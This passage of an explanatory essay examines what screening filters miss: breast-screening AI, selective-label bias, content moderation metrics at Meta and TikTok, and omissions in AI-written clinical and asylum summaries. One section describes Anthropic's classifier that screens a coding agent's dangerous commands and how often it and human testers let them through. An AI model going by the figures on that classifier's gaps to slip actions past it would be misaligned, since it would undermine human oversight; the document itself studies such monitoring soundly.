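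Of the 732 Norwegian cancers the filter would have cleared, radiologists had found 107 at screening, which was 1.8% of all the cancers found that way. The other 625 were interval cancers, diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one, and were 34.5% of all interval cancers. Since the radiologists had also cleared the women with interval cancers, the filter would have directly caused 107 more cancers to go undetected at screening. Most of these were probably hard to judge, because only 12 had received a score above 2 from both radiologists on a five-point scale of suspicion.

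Anthropic's 17% figure has a different weakness. The company took the 52 dangerous actions in its test from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded actions that nobody recognised as dangerous, and the classifier might miss those more often.

### Why retraining can preserve the misses

Developers often improve a model by retraining it on what reviewers found. When reviewers examine only flagged cases, their findings don't show whether the model was right to clear the rest. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of this problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing, among other fields.

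Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, half from employees and half from self-employed people. In each group, one claim in ten contains an error, but the office's software is much better at finding errors in employees' claims. Reviewers examine every flagged claim and catch every error in it.

| | Employees | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
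| Claims flagged and reviewed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors found | 400 | 10 |
| Apparent error rate if unreviewed claims count as correct | 8% | 0.2% |
| Error rate among reviewed claims | 20% | 10% |

If the office counts unreviewed claims as correct, employees appear 40 times as likely as self-employed people to have an error in their claim. A model trained on these records would flag even fewer self-employed people, and reviewers would then find even fewer errors among them. Using only the reviewed claims is better, but employees still appear twice as likely to have an error when the real rates are equal. The software flagged only 410 of the 1,000 errors, but the office would think it had caught them all, because every error the office knew about came from a flagged claim.

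*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) supports this distinction and examines how models inherit bias from human decisions, such as whom the police search. A model can reproduce the bias if its developers assume that searching everyone else would have found nothing, or if they train it to predict whom the police will search. Training it on what the searches found can sometimes reverse the bias.

Leaving out the unreviewed cases does not always solve the problem, however. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers such as lenders, who learn whether applicants repay only for those they accept. It proves that repeatedly retraining on accepted applicants alone can end arbitrarily far from the result of retraining on all applicants. This can happen even if the lender's decisions do not affect how applicants behave.

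Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the types of case it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here. One reason is that if reviewers never see a certain type of case, there are none to give more weight to. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if almost all experts would dismiss a certain kind of report, a developer could treat it as harmless. This is reasonable unless the experts all make the same mistake, which the model will then learn.

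Food assistance partly avoids the problem because state auditors review a random sample of households every month, flagged or not. The simulation trains its risk model on those reviews. Breast-screening programmes learn some of the missing outcomes months or years later, when women develop interval cancers. An airport may never find out about a knife in a cleared bag. For systems like the airport's, an audit sample may be the only regular source of information about misses.

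### The case for screening

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on healthy women. Airport operators who screen bags have a similar job, and Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence* argues that having to look at every bag leads to boredom. A filter that removes most of the harmless cases could help both groups concentrate on the rest.

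Many cases may get no attention even without a filter. A state audit found that New York's domestic violence hotline left about 20% of calls and 15% of texts unanswered (BTPM, *State comptroller audit raises concerns about response to domestic violence calls*, 2026). Some public defenders in Louisiana, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had as many as 1,000 clients. The 17 people in this kind of work interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saw the most promise for AI in going through large volumes of digital evidence. If a lawyer has no time to watch 200 hours of police video, software that picks out ten hours may miss something important, but the lawyer would also miss things without the software.

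People also miss problems in the cases they do review. Before Allegheny County introduced its model, call screeners dismissed one in four of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. These risk ratings came from the model, so some of the dismissals may have been correct. Once the county introduced the model, screeners investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, but they did not rely on the scores alone. When a fault caused wrong scores to be displayed, their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. They could do this because they could still read the reports.

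Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the strongest comparison between human and automated screening. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each worked with the agent and received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so replacing them with the classifier would have let those six through but blocked 800 that the testers did not refuse.

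The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many don't read them closely, although most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who already checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

In a Danish study of chest X-rays, the software also missed less than people did. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 percentage points more than radiologists' reports identified, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. It achieved this by clearing very few X-rays. AuntMinnie reported that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all the examinations, which left radiologists with most of their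 work. Researchers from the same group later tested software that cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of normal X-rays while keeping a sensitivity of at least 98%. It had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, according to Healthcare in Europe.

The best test of a filter in breast screening is a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, that compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI labelled low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the second method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase to meet the trial's standard for being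 no worse than ordinary reading.

Radiologists must have found the extra cancers with the AI support they had for the remaining third of examinations, because the filter only removes examinations. A programme that used the same support for every examination might have found even more cancers, but would have saved much less time.

Another option is to have one radiologist read the low-risk examinations instead of two or none. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several versions of this arrangement, with AI as the second reader. One reduced workload by 44% and missed one cancer that ordinary double reading had found. A more cautious version reduced workload by 37% and missed none, and a radiologist would still have looked at every woman's images.

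## Content moderation and the harmful material no reviewer sees

Unlike mammograms, posts on a large social media platform are too numerous for people to check every one. TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads in three months. Watching each for ten seconds would take about 200,000 people working full time. Software therefore decides what happens to most posts, and reviewers see only a small share.

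### How a post reaches a reviewer

Suppose someone uploads a captioned picture to a platform that scores posts from 0 to 100. The thresholds below are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. Software converts the picture into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known forbidden material, such as images of child abuse. If they match, it removes the post.
2. If nothing matches, classifiers score the picture and caption for different kinds of violation.
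3. If the score is 95 or more, the software removes the post automatically.
4. If the score is between 60 and 95, the post joins a queue for human review.
5. If the score is below 60, the post stays up and no reviewer looks at it.
6. If a user reports the post, the platform considers it again.

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar division of work on Facebook. Software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for staff to review.

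Users can report harmful posts that the classifiers miss, but a report does not guarantee that a person will look at the post. Meta says that when its software can analyse a reported post, the software decides whether to act without human review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company has also begun using large language models to take posts out of review queues when the posts are very likely to be harmless. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but it also adds a second filter.

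### How platforms rank the queue

Meta's software first sends each post to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. It then ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Posts that users report and those that software detects go through the same ranking. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many about trivial or harmless posts, so they had too little time for the worst material.

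Meta's account does not give a formula, but suppose a platform multiplied the three factors. A post with a severity of 3 out of 10, an expected 50,000 views and a 40% chance of breaking the rules would score 60,000. A death threat with a severity of 10, an expected 30 views and a 90% chance would score 270. If reviewers ran out of time before reaching the threat, it would stay up, like the complaint ranked 450th.

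Meta says it prioritises posts that could cause harm offline, which should move a death threat up the queue, but only if the software recognises the threat. A message such as "see you outside school tomorrow" might look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the two people involved.

### Why a high proactive rate can hide misses

Platforms often publish a proactive rate, which Kieran Maynard's *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* defines as the share of removed material that the platform took down before any user reported it:

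proactive rate = items removed before any report / all items removed.

TikTok's worldwide proactive rate was 99.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*. The rate counts only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful videos that TikTok catches. If one in 1,000 of the videos that TikTok left up in late 2025 broke its rules, it missed about 35 million, and its proactive rate for that quarter would still have been 99.1%.

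The rate can rise even while a platform misses more harmful material. Suppose its software gets better at detecting familiar slurs, but some abusers switch to a code word that neither the software nor most users recognise. The software then removes most of the familiar slurs before anyone can report them, and few people report the code word.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 1,000 | 1,500 |
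| Removed before any report | 600 | 760 |
| Removed after a report | 200 | 40 |
| Never removed | 200 | 700 |
| Proactive rate | 75% | 95% |
| Share of abusive posts removed | 80% | 53% |
| Share of all views that showed an abusive post | 0.05% | 0.12% |

The platform removes 800 posts in each quarter. Its proactive rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the number of abusive posts that it leaves up more than triples.

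Facebook's history shows how far apart the proactive rate and sensitivity can be. Its proactive rate for hate speech rose from 24% to 95% in the first few years of reporting, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount Of Hate Speech Facebook Found On Its Platform Doubled* (2020). But in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be right. If users posted 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 4,000, including 3,800 that its software found before users reported them, the proactive rate would be 95% and the sensitivity 4%.

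### What prevalence adds

The last row of the table shows prevalence, the share of all views that showed material that breaks the rules. To estimate it, a platform takes a random sample of views and has people label the content in each. If 120 of 100,000 sampled views showed an abusive post, the estimated prevalence would be 0.12%. Because the sample does not depend on a classifier or a user report, it can include posts that nobody flagged. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives this as a reason for using the measure, since people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it.

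Prevalence is much better evidence about misses than the proactive rate, but it measures exposure rather than the number of missed posts. If the 700 abusive posts that the platform never removed were threats that only their targets saw, they would add 700 views out of 10 million, or 0.007 percentage points, to prevalence, and a single popular video could add more.

A worldwide average can also hide a serious failure in one language. Suppose that 1% of views are in a language whose classifier barely works, and that 2% of those views show violating content, compared with 0.05% in other languages. People who use that language would be 40 times as likely to see such content, but the published overall prevalence would rise only from 0.05% to about 0.07%.

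The estimate also depends on how well people label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers. Before that training, labellers had presumably missed some violations, so the earlier figures were too low.

Meta has since started using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This could make larger samples affordable. But if similar models both moderate posts and label the sample, they may miss the same code words in both jobs, and the prevalence estimate would then be too low because it leaves out harmful posts that moderation also missed. Having people independently label part of the sample would help detect this.

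### Languages, coded abuse and private messages

A classifier needs examples in a language to work well in it. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR examined the company's moderation during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR found that Meta had left up too much Hebrew content that broke its rules, largely because it had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. Meta did have one for Arabic, and wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew. Gaps in the software can therefore make moderation uneven between the two sides of a conflict.

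Human reviewers have not filled every language gap. In 2020, Facebook's roughly 15,000 reviewers together spoke just over 50 languages, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's previous systems covered about 80 languages, and its newer ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. That could be a large improvement, but a system may not detect abuse equally well in every language it covers. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the AI has trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

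People who want to avoid detection also change what they post. Matching works only on material that someone has already identified, and a classifier trained on older drug slang may not recognise newly adopted emoji. Meta says its newer models can follow such changes. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, are more cautious. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

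WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that only participants can read them, which means Meta's servers cannot scan the text for abuse. A participant can report a message, but people sharing illegal material with each other have no reason to. Even without encryption, a post in a small group may get few reports because the members agree with it.

Better software can reveal how much earlier systems missed. Meta (2026) says a new AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught, or about 1.8 million a year at that rate. Another system caught more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These are Meta's own early tests, and they probably feature areas where AI did especially well. Still, they show that reviewers had been missing a great deal, so going back to human review alone would not solve the problem.

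### Meta's narrower detection in 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal and high-severity content instead of looking for every kind of violation. For less serious violations, Meta would "rely on someone reporting an issue", as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. For teenagers, it still hid other harmful content, such as bullying, without waiting for a report.

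Meta said it was removing too many harmless posts. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals might have been mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, it switched off some of its less accurate systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before removing a post.

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that weekly mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that this was partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

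Meta's own figures suggest that mistakes fell partly because it removed less content. About one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even if the share had been two in ten before the change, halving it would only have halved the number of mistakes if removals had held steady. For mistakes to fall by 75%, removals must also have fallen by about half. This calculation is rough because it combines American and worldwide figures. But removals of hateful content on Facebook did fall to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

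Fewer removals do not prove that Meta missed more violations, because the company relaxed its hate speech rules at the same time and so allowed some posts it would once have removed. In the first quarter, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, though bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The extra posts that Meta left up may have had few views or no longer counted as violations.

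The clearest increase was in violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta's quarterly reports and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) give the following history.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
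| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely better training and procedures for the people labelling samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in mid-2026 was about three times as high as in late 2024. Meta accepts that its effort to reduce mistakes caused part of the increase, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much. Meta could find out by having the same people relabel samples from before and after January 2025 under the same rules.

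The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta might stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas. Later figures show that removals fell sharply but came nowhere near stopping. Even after the change, Meta wrongly removed at least 36.5 million items from Facebook and 16.2 million from Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle News' *Meta Reports 90% Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta publishes its precision, the share of removals that are correct, but a full comparison would also need its sensitivity, the share of violating content that it removes.

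### Replacing human reviewers with AI

Large platforms have also been cutting the number of people who review content. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). At the time, automated tools flagged more than 85% of the videos it removed, according to DESIblitz. By the second quarter of 2026, automated detection accounted for more than 97% of about 188 million removals. TikTok also planned to cut about 300 jobs in Dublin, a centre for its safety work, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds of layoffs in Ireland and Spain as TikTok and Meta turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere.

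In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Large language models have already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and the company plans to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

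The change is partly meant to protect reviewers. Former moderators in Kenya, some of whom earned as little as $1.50 an hour, have described severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic material, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). TikTok says automation has reduced the number of graphic videos its staff view by 60%. Having people check more posts to catch more misses would expose them to some of that material again.

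Meta also argues that AI does the job better. Its tests show that the new models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Sources told the Financial Times that the main motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies this.

The 10% improvement is relative to what reviewers found, so the models could still miss few violations or many. If reviewers found 90 of every 100 violations, the models would find 99 and miss one, but if reviewers found only 40, the models would find 44 and miss 56. Meta also judges its models by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a violation that both miss would count as a correct decision.

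Employees who spoke to the Guardian described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or more of their staff. Most of their examples were of harmless posts that the AI had wrongly removed. These examples don't show that wrongful removals are more common than missed harmful posts, because a user who loses an account has a reason to complain, while the target of a threat may not know that the platform could have stopped it.

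Under Meta's plan, people will still make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. But they will see these cases only after software or a user has brought them to Meta's attention, so their reviews will do little to find violations that both software and users have missed.

Cutting reviewers could also make future misses harder to correct. Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Posts that nobody reviews add no decisions to that training data, so with fewer reviewers, the models may take longer to learn a new code word. Aswad and colleagues recommend regular audits of how the models perform in practice, with people involved in retraining them. They also want Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

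### What the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, platforms must explain what they use automated tools for, describe the safeguards and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. Article 42 also requires them to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language and state how many moderators they have for each.

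These breakdowns could reveal gaps that don't show up in a worldwide average, such as a classifier that works well in German but poorly in Maltese. But the requirement covers only official EU languages. It leaves out Arabic, Turkish and other languages that many people in Europe speak, as well as languages used mainly in other parts of the world.

The reports also cover how cases reach a platform. Meta says its own include requests from EU governments and any reports from users and "trusted flaggers" that led to removals or restrictions. Trusted flaggers are organisations with recognised expertise whose reports platforms must handle first. It is a useful warning if they often find serious violations that the software had cleared, but they can't report material they don't see.

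TikTok, which has 178 million monthly users in the EU, reported about 112 million removals for the second half of 2025. Global Dating Insights writes that the company's systems dealt with 93.8% of "all violating content" without human review. But TikTok can count only the violations it found, so this figure measures how much of its enforcement was automatic. Like the proactive rate, it excludes everything TikTok missed.

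Published error rates can have the same gap. The Act does not define "rate of error", so a platform could use the share of automated removals that it later reversed. TikTok, for example, reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%. That share probably understates wrongful removals, since not everyone appeals, and it doesn't measure how much harmful material the platform missed. Someone who reports a post can challenge the platform's decision to leave it up, but there is no such appeal for posts that no one has reported.

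A platform could therefore have a low published error rate while its software misses most abuse. The Act does not require platforms to publish prevalence, but it requires large ones to pay for yearly independent audits and to give approved researchers access to some data. Researchers who obtained a random sample of posts or views, including those the software had cleared, could estimate the misses in each language.

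## What AI-written summaries leave out

A summary selects which facts within a single case its reader sees, unlike a moderation filter, which selects whole posts for a reviewer. The summary works as a screening filter for someone who reads nothing else, like the manager whose summary left out the cracked beam, and the text gives no sign that anything is missing.

A summary is meant to leave things out. When software reduces a fifty-page interview to one page, it has to omit most of the interview, and usually nobody needs what is missing. An omission is an error only if the missing fact could have changed what the reader did. Researchers who measure omissions therefore have to decide which facts matter, and their results depend heavily on how they decide.

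### Checking for inventions and omissions

A lawyer can check an AI-written court document for invented cases by looking up each case it cites. But if the document leaves out a binding appeal ruling, there is no citation to that ruling for the lawyer to look up. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research.

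On legal AI, Williams cites a database of more than 2,000 incidents involving AI-invented material. Researchers have also measured how often particular legal tools give wrong answers, but not how serious the errors are or how likely a lawyer is to catch them. There is therefore no reliable omission rate for legal AI.

Omissions from a summary should be easier to find than a missing precedent, which could be in any of thousands of judgments. A reader can compare a summary of a transcript with every page of the original. But this takes at least as long as reading the transcript, so a reader who always does it gains little from having a summary.

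### How often clinical notes leave something out

The best measurements concern AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements, leaving 618. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained an error of some kind and 15.4% contained an omission.

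The error rate depends heavily on the standard used. When the researchers told the same model to judge leniently, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors but also judged all nine rejected ones in the same test to be genuine, so the strict count leaves out some real errors.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. The strict standard may explain much of that gap. A reviewer can prove a wrong dose by quoting the note and the transcript, but can often defend an omission as a reasonable choice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports that 32.2% of possible wrong doses survived attempts to refute them, compared with only 6.1% of possible omissions.

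*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They could check each note against their memory of the visit, but could not report missing details that they had also forgotten. The table lists this pilot with three other measurements, including one in which 50 doctors checked notes sentence by sentence.

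| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes from three commercial scribes with a confirmed omission | 15.4% of 565 |
| Notes that physicians said had an accidental omission | 18% of 356 |
| Omissions in AI drafts of emergency department discharge notes | 6 in 50 drafts |
| Transcript sentences with content missing from the note | 3.45% |

The last figure looks much lower than the others because each note has many facts that could be left out. Suppose a consultation contains ten important facts and a scribe has a 98% chance of recording each one. If omissions are independent, the chance of recording all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of notes lack at least one important fact. The scribe's supplier could still truthfully advertise that it records 98% of important facts.

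People leave things out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the source of the discharge-note figure, compared each of the six omissions with notes that six physicians had written without AI. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the items were probably not critical to safety, though software and physicians could also overlook the same important things. Fox and colleagues used AI to audit 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies of all grades were missing facts.

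### What doctors notice in a draft

One of the 50 discharge drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the invented treatment, and only the least experienced left it in. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* likewise found that clinicians often correct details already in the text, such as names and doses. Edits can't reveal omissions that nobody noticed, so a draft with few edits may be complete or may lack something important. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

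In a 2025 experiment, Biro and others planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. This suggests that people are not always worse at finding omissions than objective errors.

The physicians reviewed the messages without the source document, which may explain why they missed false details and omissions at similar rates. A false detail is hard to check without the source, while a doctor who knows what a good reply should contain may notice a missing warning. Someone reading a summary of a stranger's interview has less idea of what it should contain. The physicians missed at least two-thirds of each kind of error, so their review was a weak safeguard against either.

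Reviewing AI drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply than they would writing one themselves.

### Care records that play down women's needs

Some omissions form a pattern that is visible only across many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for such a pattern at the London School of Economics with records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman used software to make otherwise identical male and female versions of each record, then had four language models summarise both.

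Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the male and female versions of the records. Google's Gemma used 4.7% more terms about physical health and 8.1% more about mental health when the person was a man. Some individual differences were large, though these averages look small. One summary reported that a man had been treated in hospital for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". When the same record described a woman, the summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

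Omission was the main explanation for the gap, which Gemma could also have produced by adding false illnesses to men's summaries. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 fabricated mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities.

A check for false statements would have found none in the woman's summary, because she did have health complications. A social worker who read only that summary might still have thought her needs were less serious than the man's. Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care. Both models date from 2024. The records were no longer than 500 words, so the effect could differ for case files that span decades.

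### Asylum interviews in the Home Office pilot

Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, which can produce transcripts of 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The figure combines the two faults, so the share with a known omission could be up to 9%.

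Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool. But this comparison could not show what happens when a summary leaves out something important, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty.

Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because participants in other experiments often misjudged how an aid affected them. Only 42% of the 26 people who answered a survey thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

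In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that the tool had become operational on 27 April and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Reading it gives them a chance to find anything the summary left out, but how carefully they read depends partly on where the time saving comes from. A caseworker who has already read the transcript can safely use the summary as a reminder, but one who skims the transcript because the summary seems complete may miss what the software missed.

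Norris also said the department was planning feedback arrangements like those for its policy search tool, which include an inbox for reporting errors. Caseworkers can report an omission only if they notice it, so they will probably report more wrong details than missing ones. The claimant might recognise a missing fact at once, but the Home Office does not share the tools' output with claimants, according to a legal opinion reported on by EIN, an immigration law information service.

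Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, reports that the Home Office has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model. Outsiders therefore can't check what the model has to include, and the wording of an instruction can make a large difference.

### How a narrow instruction causes omissions

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios. Each contained a lung nodule (a small lump) and a second, safety-critical finding, such as a life-threatening collapsed lung. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions. The table shows how often they mentioned the second finding.

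| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule | Report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The models were able to report the finding, as their responses to the open instruction show. When told to report only the nodule, they did what the user asked. The work-up request is more worrying, because a doctor could easily make it without meaning to exclude an emergency. In Shin's wider tests of seven models, the effect ranged from minimal to complete. One leading model reliably reported the danger despite the narrow task.

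One objection is that a model has made no mistake if it followed its instructions. Shin replies that people focused on a task overlook things in much the same way. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. Whoever is at fault, a doctor who receives a nodule report with no mention of a collapsed lung can't tell whether the lung was normal or the model reported only what it was asked to.

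A hospital could test for omissions by giving the model the same scans twice, once with its usual instruction and once with an open-ended one. In a trial with 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate model review the case with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every missing finding.

### Why AI judges overlook omissions

Companies already use language models, called LLM judges, to compare a text with its source and flag problems. Shin's result suggests simply having a judge check each summary for anything missing, an approach that failed when Fox and colleagues tested it on longer material.

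The researchers first corrected a set of consultation notes to match their transcripts. They then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered a fact in others. This gave them 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact and 112 clean notes.

The judge's score was how often it rated a faulty note below its clean version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

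In ordinary use, a judge has no clean version of the note to compare against. The judge version that scored highest on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a note had an omission. Another judge version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the clean ones.

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the judges.

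| Remedy | Average change in score on omissions | Effect when judging single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +0.05 | More flags on both faulty and clean notes |
| Ask for a score out of ten instead of yes or no | +0.05 | Fewer flags on both |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 | Little change |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | +0.05 | Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, with 12.1% of clean notes flagged both times |
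| Have software rewrite the instructions repeatedly | −0.02 and 0.00 in two final tests | No useful gain |

The explicit instruction looks most promising, since it nearly doubled detection without adding false alarms. But the judge still missed three-quarters of the omissions and flagged about one in eight clean notes. Its score was 0.556, close to chance.

Fox and colleagues argue that judges have trouble detecting omissions because an omission leaves them nothing to examine. A judge can compare an incorrect dose with the transcript, but asking whether anything is missing doesn't direct it to any particular fact. They cite a 2025 test called AbsenceBench, in which models had trouble finding deleted text even with the original beside it. Inserting markers where text had been deleted restored much of the lost performance. A checker can't insert such markers in a real summary without already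 knowing what is missing.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

The remedy that worked replaced the open question with many specific ones:

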